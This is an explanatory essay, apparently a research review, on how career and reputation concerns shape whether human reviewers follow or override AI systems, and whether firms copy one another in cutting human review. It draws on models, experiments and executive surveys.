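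In equilibrium, good reviewers always give their own verdict. Weak reviewers who disagree with the system follow it with probability γ and override it otherwise, where γ makes both choices equally good for their reputation. The table shows the head of claims' estimate of the probability that a reviewer is good. H is a good reviewer's accuracy and L is a weak reviewer's.

| Reviewer's verdict | The system was right | The system was wrong |
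|---|---|---|
| Same as the system's | H/(H + L + γ(1 − L)) = 54% | (1 − H)/((1 − H) + (1 − L) + γL) = 13% |
| Different from the system's | (1 − H)/((1 − H) + (1 − γ)(1 − L)) = 31% | H/(H + (1 − γ)L) = 73% |

In this example γ is about 45%. When a weak reviewer disagrees with the system, the system is right 73% of the time, so the reviewer's estimate averages about 43% whether the reviewer overrides the system or follows it. When a good reviewer disagrees, the reviewer is right 69% of the time, so the estimate averages 60% if the reviewer overrides the system and 26% if the reviewer follows it.

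Weak reviewers therefore override the system in 55% of their disagreements with it, and most of those overrides are mistakes. Out of 1,000 invoices, the reviewers and the system together get about 205 wrong. The system alone would get 200 wrong, and the total would be 150 if weak reviewers always accepted the system's answer. In Weitzner's own example, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, the stronger workers 62%, and the weaker workers 55%. The weaker workers defer to the algorithm in only 1.5% of disagreements, and overall accuracy falls to 58.5%.

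With the same reviewers and a worse or better system, Weitzner's equations give these results.

| Accuracy of the system alone | With reviewers, if weak ones always gave way | With reviewers who protect their reputations | How often weak reviewers give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 76% | 22% |
| 80% | 85% | 79.5% | 45% |
| 85% | 87.5% | 82% | 54% |

Weak reviewers defer more often to a better system because overriding it is more likely to be a mistake. Good reviewers also disagree with a better system less often, so an override is weaker evidence of skill. But weak reviewers' behavior improves too slowly to keep up with the system. As the system's accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, the reviewers go from adding six percentage points of accuracy to subtracting three.

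In Weitzner's model, a reviewer's reputation suffers most when they agree with the system and it is wrong. The experiments on blame suggested that following the system was the safer choice, but the employer in this model judges only the reviewer's skill, not who deserves the blame.

### Why the company may then drop its reviewers

Weitzner concludes that firms will either adopt algorithms more slowly or do without people in more tasks than they otherwise would. The invoice example can produce either result. With reviewers but no AI system, 75% of the company's verdicts are correct. Buying the system would raise that to 85% if weak reviewers followed it. With their overrides, accuracy reaches only 79.5%, and that gain may not be worth the price.

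Now suppose the company already has the system, each wrong verdict costs $400, and review costs $15 an invoice. If reviewers used the system well, they would prevent 50 errors per 1,000 invoices, saving $20,000 for $15,000 in wages. Because they protect their reputations, they add about five errors instead. A head of claims who compared the system alone with the system plus reviewers would find more errors with the reviewers, and would drop them.

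A company could make that decision without a rival to copy or a forgiving board. It would look like the honest case, where a company ends review after a successful trial, although this company could have made review worthwhile by judging its reviewers differently. Like any trial, the comparison also misses rare disasters, so the company may give up its protection against a fraud ring because of reviewers' mistakes in routine cases.

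Weitzner considers several remedies and finds problems with each. If only the reviewer could see the system's verdict, nobody could count overrides, but the people who maintain the system need to see its verdicts, and the company would be tempted to look. If reviewers had to decide before seeing the verdict, they would report honestly, but the head of claims still couldn't tell good reviewers from weak ones. Fixed long-term pay would remove the motive to impress, but might attract mainly weak reviewers.

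Weitzner notes that the model applies only to decisions that are important and not too frequent, since otherwise the employer soon learns who is skilled. Someone who checks 40 invoices a day builds a record quickly, at least if the company finds out which ones were forged, so the model fits large or unusual claims better. The model also applies only if some people are better than the algorithm. Once the system is better than every reviewer, overriding it can't show superior judgment, and the company has no reason to want the reviewers' forecasts.

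### What happens when an evaluator can see who relies on AI

In July 2025, David Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to test whether people use AI less when someone can see them using it (Almog, 2026, *Barriers to AI Adoption*). The job was to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "oven". Workers chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI model that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. Everyone earned $10, and 30% would receive an offer to repeat the job for $20, based partly on a score from a human resources specialist.

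The specialist saw how many final answers each worker got right and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of the workers, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers what the specialist would see, and that the specialist would score them on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI assistance.

Workers whose reliance on AI was private switched to its answer in 30.5% of rounds and got 79.1% of final answers right. Workers whose reliance the specialist could see switched in 26.2% of rounds and got 76.4% right. This second group spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but it was no more accurate, and they were no better at spotting bad recommendations. The loss in accuracy was about what Almog would expect if they had rejected the extra recommendations at random.

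This is strong evidence that visibility reduces AI use, because the workers whom the specialist could observe were chosen at random. Anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored about 85%. Workers scored almost six points lower than that even in private, and visibility lowered their scores by another 2.7 points. Visibility therefore explains only part of the shortfall, and overconfidence or simple distrust of the AI may account for much of the rest.

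The workers' fears also differed from those in Weitzner's model. None of them was more accurate unaided than the AI, so an override could hardly prove that a worker was better. Almog let workers choose one quality for the company to praise in public feedback. When the feedback was also supposed to show whether they had relied on AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment rose from 12% to 26%, while the shares choosing effort and skill fell. They seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking incompetent.

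Almog told half of the observed workers that the specialist already knew they had good records on Upwork. Despite this reassurance, they avoided the AI just as much as the other half. Some said the specialist's higher expectations were a reason to use it less.

Almog later asked 93 of the observed workers to rate other workers, and paid them based on how accurate those workers turned out to be. They still rated workers lower for using AI, and treated three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer. An experienced reviewer promoted to supervise others may therefore penalize the behavior they once feared showing.

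The effect occurs even without career concerns. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did a similar task and then had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. If they expected the caller to review their AI use as well, they used the AI 4.5 points less and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, although the caller's opinion could not affect their pay. So a company that guaranteed its reviewers' jobs might still find them overriding the system out of embarrassment.

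### Umpires whom a machine can correct

Tennis offers evidence from experienced professionals, though here the machine corrects the human. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an umpire's call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system, then shows the whole stadium where the ball landed. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterward. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in both groups, so the researchers knew which of the umpires' original calls were wrong.

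When players could challenge calls, umpires wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often on balls that landed up to 20 millimeters out, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 percentage points less often on balls that landed up to 20 millimeters in. The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct. It has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to replay the point, which can start another argument. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, that usually settles the point. Within a match, umpires also tended to avoid repeating the kind of mistake that Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

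Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. When the researchers compared only the same events before and after adoption, the estimates became less precise, but the shift was still sizable. Umpires' error rate within 100 millimeters of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance, so there is no sign that they became careless because a machine would catch their mistakes.

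The umpires' behavior shows that professionals change their decisions when a machine may correct them in public. It doesn't show that people override machines to look skilled, because the umpires couldn't override Hawk-Eye. An insurer that used AI to check its employees' decisions could see a similar change. Employees who dreaded reversals might refuse more of the doubtful claims, because reversing a refusal pleases the customer, while reversing a payment means asking for the money back.

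Almog and colleagues calculate that this response can make electronic review worth more or less to a firm than its employees' past mistakes would suggest. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful and corrections are free, the tennis figures justify spending 32% more on review. If an uncorrected wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, they justify spending less.

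### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Workers who hide their use of AI are not imagining the penalty. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people, who expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work. Observers did think less of people who used it. They also judged them more harshly than people who had help from a colleague or from other software, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*

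In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, a study by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), reviewers who saw identical code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the engineer had written it with AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The penalty for using AI seems to depend on the task. People object much less to using AI for practical work, such as writing code or organizing schedules, than for social tasks, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Checking invoices is practical work, so the penalty there may be fairly small. It could be larger for an employee who uses AI to write to a bereaved customer.

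These studies mostly concern people who chose to use AI, but a claims reviewer has to work with whatever system the company has installed. Colleagues can't reasonably take using it as a sign of laziness, though they can still notice which reviewers never disagree with it.

### When it helps to hide the AI's reasons

*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that career concerns can make reviewers follow a system less readily when it explains itself, because the explanation reveals what kind of disagreement the reviewer has with the system.

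Suppose the system flags an invoice that the reviewer thought was genuine. The system may have detected something the reviewer missed, such as an invoice number that appeared on an earlier claim. Li and colleagues call this an attention difference, and a reviewer can admit to it without much embarrassment. Or both may have registered that the repair was expensive, but only the system treated that as suspicious. This is a comprehension difference, and a reviewer who defers to the system admits that its judgment is better.

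If the system gives its reasons, a highly skilled reviewer will accept corrections about missed facts but reject those about judgment. A less skilled reviewer would make better decisions by accepting both, but rejects corrections about judgment too, because accepting them would reveal the lack of skill.

If the system gives only its verdict, a skilled reviewer who disagrees can't tell whether the system detected something new or merely weighed the same facts differently. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and the chance of forgery is 90% under the first and 20% under the second. The overall chance is then 55%, so the skilled reviewer follows the system. Weaker reviewers can then follow it too without revealing that they are less skilled.

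The skilled reviewer now sometimes defers to the system when its judgment is worse, so overall accuracy improves only if enough reviewers are weak. Hiding the reasons also loses information when the reviewer and the system agree. Both might approve an invoice for different reasons, even though the system had detected a detail that would have changed the reviewer's mind. Li and colleagues find that explanations generally improve decisions when reviewers have no career concerns.

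Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Li and colleagues cite research in which employees followed an inventory algorithm they could not interpret more than a similarly accurate one they could, and performed better with it. Career concerns may not have been the cause, since people might also follow an unexplained recommendation because they have nothing specific to dispute.

Hiding the system's reasons from human reviewers has another drawback, which the model leaves out. Reviewers who see only the system's verdicts are less likely to notice that a fraud ring has learned to supply exactly the details the system looks for when it approves invoices. The company might get better decisions on ordinary invoices but weaker protection against the disaster that justified having reviewers.

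Li and colleagues also consider letting people consult the AI privately and submit a single decision. This keeps the reasons available and hides only whether the reviewer gave way to the AI. It fits Almog's finding that workers did better when nobody could see their reliance on AI, but it prevents the head of claims from learning what the reviewers contribute.

### Employers who demand that staff use AI

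Much of this evidence dates from before 2026, when many employers began measuring and rewarding their staff's use of AI. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI in their performance reviews but gives no credit for time saved. People may even lose their jobs for using too little AI. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) that 26 employees are suing Meta, alleging that it counted their AI use when it chose whom to lay off.

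Workers who once hid their AI use now have a reason to advertise it. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down.

The best evidence on such demands comes from a large medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send an internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Less Is More* that many more employees tried the assistant, but monthly totals clustered at 200 and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and about nine-tenths of the drop was in repeated or irrelevant queries. Useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

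Some companies have reconsidered pushing employees to use AI more. Amazon closed a ranking of employees' AI activity after employees ran pointless tasks to climb it, according to 虎嗅网. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports that companies are changing incentives as they begin to feel the cost of AI use.

A quota for using AI does not remove the motive for overriding it that Weitzner's model describes. The medical device company counted queries, not how often employees accepted the answers. A claims reviewer could consult the system 200 times a month, overrule it whenever doing so might impress someone, and score well on both AI use and independent judgment.

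The penalty for relying on AI could fade as more evaluators use AI themselves. In a hiring experiment in Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, evaluators who didn't use AI were the ones who hired AI users less often. But the workers in Almog's experiment had all used AI and still marked others down for it. Young people may not be more forgiving either. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people rated family doctors as less competent and less warm if the doctors said they used AI, and the effect was stronger among younger participants. But patients may judge differently from employers, and nobody seems to have repeated Almog's experiment in a company that rewards AI use.

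If employers did reward people for following AI, workers would probably make the opposite mistake and follow it too often. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the answer of an AI that is 85% reliable whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. A worker who is penalized for switching might do it only when less than 75% sure, and so keep some answers that are less likely to be right than the AI's. Rewarding switching would also lower accuracy, because the worker might switch even when 90% sure of a different answer.

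Like fear of blame, a bonus for agreeing would also make human review look pointless, because reviewers would hardly ever overrule the system.

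## Whether firms follow one another in adopting AI and dropping human review

If several insurers drop human review within a few months, their managers may have copied one another, or a better AI model may have reached them all at once. Economists can distinguish these explanations by telling some companies, chosen at random, how many of their competitors use AI. All the companies have access to the same technology, so if those given the figure make different plans from the rest, the news about competitors must be the reason. Researchers have run three large experiments of this kind in Europe, but they studied investment in AI or its adoption, not the removal of human review.

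### Telling companies what their competitors do

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, added an experiment to a survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. At the end of 2025, senior executives at 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries guessed what share of firms of similar size in their sector had invested in AI by that June. They made one guess for their own country and one for Germany, France and Italy together. The researchers then told half of the firms the actual figures from an earlier round of the survey. All the executives then predicted how many similar firms would invest in AI over the next 12 months, and what share of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

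Most executives had guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for their own country and 7 points for the three large ones. Those who heard the real figures expected 27.9% of similar firms at home to invest in AI over the next year, while the other executives expected 23.6%. They also planned to put 10.13% of their own investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for the other executives.

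Each of these firms heard two figures at once, but their earlier guesses had been wrong in different ways, which let Baumann and colleagues estimate the effect of each figure separately. Suppose two firms both guessed 10 points too low about their own country, and only one heard the truth. If that firm now expects 8 points more investment by competitors than the other firm does, and plans to invest 6 points more itself, each extra point of expected investment has added 0.75 points to its own plan. Across the whole sample, each extra point of investment expected from competitors at home added 0.57 points to a firm's own plan. For foreign competitors the estimate was −0.22 points, which could be due to chance. The news raised expectations by 4.3 points at home and 3.3 points abroad, so these estimates imply a rise in planned investment of 4.3 × 0.57 − 3.3 × 0.22, or 1.7 points, close to the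 overall rise of 1.8.

The executives reported plans rather than actual spending. Some may also have named a higher figure after hearing about their competitors because it seemed the right answer. But if that were the main reason for the higher figures, news about foreign firms should have had much the same effect.

A similar experiment in Italy had no clear effect on firms' plans to use AI. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms with at least 20 employees. The firms guessed what share of their competitors used robots, AI or both, and half of them then learned the actual share. On average, the guesses were almost 25 percentage points too low. Learning the actual share raised the share of firms planning to use robots by 2027 from 37.6% to 44.3%. It hardly changed plans for generative AI (down 0.2 points) or predictive AI (up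 2.1 points), but these estimates are imprecise and don't rule out increases of about 5 and 7 points.

Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons. About half of the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase than with robots. And many firms were only experimenting with AI, so news that competitors used it may have seemed less urgent than news about robots, which firms tend to use extensively.

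The design of the experiment may also have mattered. The Italian firms heard a single figure for robots and AI together, so they couldn't tell how many competitors used AI. The Italian experiment also measured only whether a firm planned to use each technology, whereas the EU result is for how much firms planned to invest. When Baumann and colleagues tested whether firms planned to invest anything in AI, the effect was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. News about competitors may lead firms that already use AI to spend more on it without leading many others to start.

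A head of claims faces both kinds of choice, since an insurer can have people check a smaller share of its claims or none of them. If the pattern carries over, news about competitors would do more to reduce human review than to end it.

The German experiment tested whether firms act on what they learn. Under the plan in Menkhoff (2024), *Firms' AI Adoption*, about 6,000 firms would take part in June 2024, in three groups. One would be told nothing, one would be told about studies in which generative AI greatly improved productivity, and one would be told how many firms in its own industry used AI. Menkhoff (2025), *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that the information made firms more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. It also made firms more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions.

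News about competitors also had its own effects. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, which is a natural response to tougher competition but does little for a manager's reputation. Firms that didn't yet use AI became more optimistic about their business, which would be odd if the news had made them afraid of falling behind. Perhaps they took their competitors' use of AI as a sign that it would benefit them too.

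### Whether reputation can explain these results

Baumann and colleagues consider two of the first section's reasons why companies move together: competition and learning from others. Cullen and colleagues consider the same two. Neither team tests whether managers were protecting their careers.

The EU evidence for competition comes from comparing groups of firms. For each extra point of expected investment by domestic competitors, smaller firms raised their own plans by 0.84 points and larger ones by 0.43. The effect was 0.80 points in markets divided among many firms and 0.42 in those that a few firms dominate. Baumann and colleagues warn that some of these estimates are unreliable. In Italy, the effect on plans for robots persisted in markets that a few firms dominate, so learning probably also plays some part.

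Career concerns could produce much the same results. A board is more likely to compare its chief executive with those of domestic competitors than with those of foreign firms, and it has more chief executives to compare with in a crowded market. The stronger responses to domestic competitors and in crowded markets therefore fit all three explanations.

Career concerns explain the response of small firms less well. More than half of the firms in the EU sample had fewer than 15 workers, and many firms of that size are run by their owners. Nobody can dismiss these owners, and they don't need to impress a future employer. If career concerns were the main reason for following competitors, small firms should have responded less than large ones, but they seem to have responded more. So firms probably follow one another for reasons that have nothing to do with careers. A hired manager at a large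 insurer might act for those reasons and also to protect a career.

Testing for career concerns would require comparing managers who have different amounts to lose. The EU survey already records each firm's type of owner, so researchers could check whether firms owned by a family or an entrepreneur respond less. *Innovation Across Borders* (Baumann et al., 2026), the experiment's registration, describes a planned comparison of firms by access to credit, since a firm that can't borrow may be unable to respond. Comparing managers by how long they have held the job would be less informative, since new managers, like inexperienced analysts, also have more to learn. A better test would compare similar managers whose job security differs by chance, such as executives whose contracts came up for renewal just before or just after the news.

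An experiment could also vary who is watching, as Almog did with the freelancers. Every head of claims would hear how many competitors had dropped human review, and a randomly chosen half would also learn that their board was about to receive the same information. For each reason a manager might follow competitors, the table shows how strongly different types of managers should respond to the news, relative to one another, if that were the only reason.

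| Manager | Competition | Learning | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the company | No difference | No difference | Weaker |
| Knows that the board will see the comparison | No difference | No difference | Stronger |
| Has run a large trial that the board can't see | No difference | Weaker | Little difference |

The outcome to measure would be the share of AI decisions that take effect before a person has approved them. Investment in AI is a poor substitute, because an insurer can double its spending on AI while an employee still approves every claim.

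Such comparisons need very large samples. Suppose the 1.8-point effect in the EU experiment were 0.9 points larger for hired managers than for owners, with equal numbers of each. That difference would be half as large as the overall effect, and the estimate of it would be twice as uncertain. To measure it with the same confidence, researchers would need 16 times as many firms, or about 53,000. No country has that many heads of claims, so varying what the board sees is more promising, provided this has a large effect.

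### What executives say they fear

Another approach is to ask executives about their motives. In early 2026, the Harris Poll surveyed 900 chief executives of companies with annual revenue above $500 million for Dataiku, which sells software for building and controlling AI systems. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports that 80% thought their job would be at risk by the end of the year if AI failed, though the headline gives 78%. Dataiku presents this as an increase from 74% a year earlier. However, the earlier poll covered 500 chief executives in Europe and the United States, according to Fortune (2025), and the new one added the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The increase may therefore be due to the change in who was surveyed.

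AI can fail by saving too little money or by doing something disastrous. A chief executive who worries about savings has a reason to cut the $3 million that the insurer in the first section spends on human review, while one who worries about a disaster has a reason to keep spending it. The 80% may include both kinds of chief executive, so the figure doesn't show whether fear for their jobs makes them more or less likely to cut human review.

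Other answers suggest that career concerns push executives both toward AI and away from it. After the 2025 poll, Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, told Fortune that many chief executives were almost afraid of losing their position for "not doing enough" about AI. In 2026, 65% worried more about investing too much and 35% about investing too little, although those worried about investing too much mainly feared committing to the wrong supplier. Dataiku also found that 79% worried about legal exposure from AI agents. *Optimistically Scared* (Seitz, 2025) describes a meeting of twenty executives from large companies who felt the same conflict. One called AI essential to the business but added that "a failed project could ruin my career".

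In Dataiku's 2026 poll, 56% of chief executives said competitors had stronger AI strategies than theirs. About half of all companies are behind a typical competitor, so this result doesn't necessarily show widespread anxiety about falling behind. In the same poll, 75% expected another chief executive to lose their job over AI, but a single dismissal anywhere would make that prediction correct.

BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, published *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), which draws on a survey of 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. Half of the chief executives agreed that their job stability depended on "getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". That is 30 points below Dataiku's figure, perhaps because BCG's question mentioned strategy and not failure.

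BCG also asked chief executives which description best matched their feelings about investing in AI. The share who felt pressured to act or risk falling behind was 26% in Britain, 23% in the United States, 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. Everywhere, many more said they were confident that AI would pay off. Some who are copying competitors may prefer to say they are confident, so the true share who feel pressured is probably higher. Still, if fear of falling behind were the main motive, more than 26% of British chief executives would probably have chosen that description.

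Michelman (2026), in *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night*, reports a further BCG finding that fits poorly with talk of panic. Chief executives ranked getting profit from AI ninth among 11 sources of stress, and only about a quarter felt high pressure to deliver it within six months. In Dataiku's poll, 62% said their board was pressing for measurable results, though the same press release elsewhere gives the figure as 67%. Both companies' findings can be true if many boards ask about AI but few insist on quick results. Michelman thinks that accountability for AI is still "ill-defined" and expects boards to become stricter. If Michelman is right, most chief executives have not yet faced the kind of judgment that theories of career concerns assume.

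Both companies have something to sell. A chief executive who fears losing their job over AI is a good prospect for Dataiku's software, and BCG ends its survey report by telling chief executives to invest decisively. These interests may have influenced which questions the companies asked and which answers they put in headlines, though that doesn't make the answers false. Chief executives' fears also exceed their usual risk of dismissal, since press reports describe only about 1% of them a year as forced out.

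People lower in the company may have more to fear. Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects Survey* (2025) describes another Harris survey for Dataiku, of executives in charge of data. They thought chief information officers and chief data officers were more likely to get blame for losses from failed AI (56%) than credit for gains (46%). Someone who expects more blame than credit has good reason to be cautious, as Holmström's model predicts. But 60% feared for their jobs if AI didn't produce measurable results within two years, and cutting the cost of human review is a quick way to produce them.

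### How often people still approve what AI does

According to the press release for Dataiku's 2026 poll, 34% of chief executives won't let AI make decisions without human approval. Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs* concluded that the other 66% let AI make business decisions autonomously, which would mean that most large companies had already given up human review.

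That conclusion doesn't follow. A Dataiku blog post about the same poll describes the 34% as companies where AI recommends and people approve. The other companies may let AI decide only small matters, or nothing at all. The press release also says that 51% of chief executives require human approval for business-critical decisions. So at least 17% of chief executives require approval for those decisions but are not among the 34%.

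The poll is also mostly about a different kind of decision. Dataiku's examples include entering a new market and moving money between investments, and it reports that AI influences about 40 important decisions a year for each chief executive. The chief executive of the insurer in the first section could insist on human approval for all 40 such decisions while nobody looks at any of the 200,000 claims the company handles each year.

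Human approval can also be a weak check on AI agents. Dayanand, in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, reports that 72% of the executives in the 2025 survey would approve critical decisions by AI agents even if they couldn't review the reasoning. Only 19% always required agents to "show their work" before approval, according to Virtualization Review. In Dataiku's 2026 press release, only a quarter of chief information officers said they could monitor all their agents in real time. Approving a recommendation without seeing the reasons can be sensible if the system has a good record. But if an executive would approve the decision whatever the reasons were, the company loses most of the protection that human approval is meant to provide.

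In a 2025 survey of 2,102 people by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, cited in BCG's 2026 report, only 10% said that AI systems in their organization had decision-making authority to a large extent. However, 35% expected this within three years. The share that had dropped human review entirely was probably smaller than 10%, because people can still check decisions that an AI system has the authority to make.

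In Dataiku's *Survey Highlights*, 74% of data executives said they would return to human-managed processes if AI made errors more than 6% of the time. A company that has stopped checking its claims would find this hard to do, because it won't know its error rate until someone starts checking again. The overall error rate is also a poor guide to the danger. In the first section, a fault made the AI system wrongly pay 20 claims out of 200,000, an error rate of 0.01%. A fraud ring could steal a great deal while the rate stayed far below 6%. For ordinary errors, 6% may be too strict, since a company whose employees made mistakes 10% of the time would be worse off if it returned to human processing at that point.

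Companies' own records would be better evidence than any of these polls. A claims system can log whether a person approved each payment before it was sent, how long they spent on it, and how often they changed the result. With such logs from many insurers, researchers could see whether approvals became rarer or faster after a competitor announced that it had automated its claims. They could also see which insurers restored human approval after an incident, and whether employees then spent longer on each claim or just went back to signing off.

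### Automating too much without copying anyone

If companies give AI systems much more authority over the next three years, they will have moved together, but not necessarily because they copied one another. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes firms that all replace too many workers with AI, even though none has managers worried about their careers.

In the model, several identical firms sell to customers who include the industry's own workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, which reduces sales across the industry. If there are ten firms, the firm that replaced the worker bears only a tenth of that loss.

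Let *s* be the saving from automating a job, *ℓ* the sales that the industry loses as a result, and *N* the number of firms. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, and *k* measures how quickly the cost rises as a firm automates more of them. Between the extremes of automating nothing and automating everything, each firm's most profitable choice is to automate a share of its jobs equal to

(s − ℓ/N) / k.

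If the firms could agree on a share that maximized their combined profit, it would be only

(s − ℓ) / k.

Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year, AI does the same job for $30,000, and the industry loses $35,000 in sales for each job automated. With *k* at $100,000 and ten firms, each firm automates 66.5% of its jobs, although they would all earn more if they all stopped at 35%. Automation then adds about $1,200 a year to a firm's profit for each job it started with, compared with about $6,100 if every firm stopped at 35%. A firm without competitors would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

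The first formula does not depend on how much other firms automate, so in this basic version of the model, news about competitors should not change a firm's plans. In the EU experiment, such news did change firms' plans for investing in AI. The basic model therefore can't fully explain how AI spreads, although firms could be both ignoring the sales they cost one another and responding to one another.

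The remedy would also be different. An agreement between firms would fail, because each would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the loss a firm imposes on others, which is $31,500 per job in this example. Having boards judge managers more fairly would change nothing, since no manager in the model is trying to look good.

The model explains layoffs better than it explains the loss of human review. An insurer could replace most of its claims staff with AI and still keep a few people to check the payments. Dismissing those reviewers too would barely reduce its sales, because they would be a tiny fraction of the people who buy insurance. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers to make the effect visible. They cite Block's job cuts as a sign that firms are moving toward displacement on that scale,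 but those cuts fit theories of imitation just as well.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a finding that is more relevant to human review. Bastani and Cachon found that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes extremely expensive to give people a good reason to check it properly. Suppose that checking a claim carefully takes effort that an employee values at $1, and that the company pays a bonus for each error caught. To make careful checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $100 if one claim in 100 is wrong, and at least $10,000 if one in 10,000 is wrong.

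Insurers that use similar AI models would reach this point at about the same time, which an outsider could easily mistake for herding.

### Saying more about AI than doing

A manager who fears looking old-fashioned may only need to exaggerate the company's AI investment, not change how the company works. In *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, Ju (2026) tested whether pressure from technologically advanced competitors leads companies to exaggerate in this way. Ju ranked companies against their peers by the AI investment they reported and by their actual investment, measured using data on employees with AI skills. A company that ranked near the top for reported investment but only in the middle for actual investment was overstating it.

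Companies under more pressure from their peers overstated more, especially where managers had reason to avoid appearing behind in technology. Competition also gives companies a reason to hide what they are doing, which *Caught up in the AI rat race*, an earlier abstract of the study, calls "AI hushing". The pressure did have less effect where companies had more to lose by revealing their plans. Ju also used AI breakthroughs, which suddenly increase the pressure to keep up, as evidence that the pressure causes the overstatement.

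This is the closest evidence for the fear of looking old-fashioned in the earlier invented example about the industry standard. But it doesn't separate managers' concern for their careers from concern about funding, because a company that seems behind may also find it harder to raise money. Ju found that companies that overstated their AI investment attracted more capital, although they performed no better than those that reported it accurately.

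Other studies confirm that talk about AI is a poor guide to its use. Boyuan Li, in *AI Washing*, compared what American public companies told investors about their AI plans on calls between 2016 and 2024 with the skills listed on their employees' résumés. When a company talked more about AI, it did not go on to employ more people with AI skills. Investors rewarded the talk at first, but the gain later reversed. Li attributes the exaggeration partly to managers who care too much about the short term.

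*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of about 2,300 Chinese companies, reports that only 12.4% of quarterly observations combined a lot of talk about AI with little investment in it. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) reports that companies' statements about AI already in use increased between 2017 and 2025, but that other statements about AI increased faster. The faster growth doesn't show that anyone was lying, because companies can legitimately discuss plans, pilot projects and risks, and such talk may be common.

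Exaggerated announcements could protect human review for a while, because they let a head of claims look modern without dropping the employee's signature. But other managers may believe them. In the EU experiment, firms underestimated how many competitors had invested in AI, so such announcements had not misled most of them about investment. Announcements could more easily mislead firms about human review, which outsiders can hardly observe. If ten insurers boasted of automated claims while their employees went on signing, the head of claims at an eleventh might drop the signature, believing everyone else had, and discover after a fraud that the other ten had kept checking.
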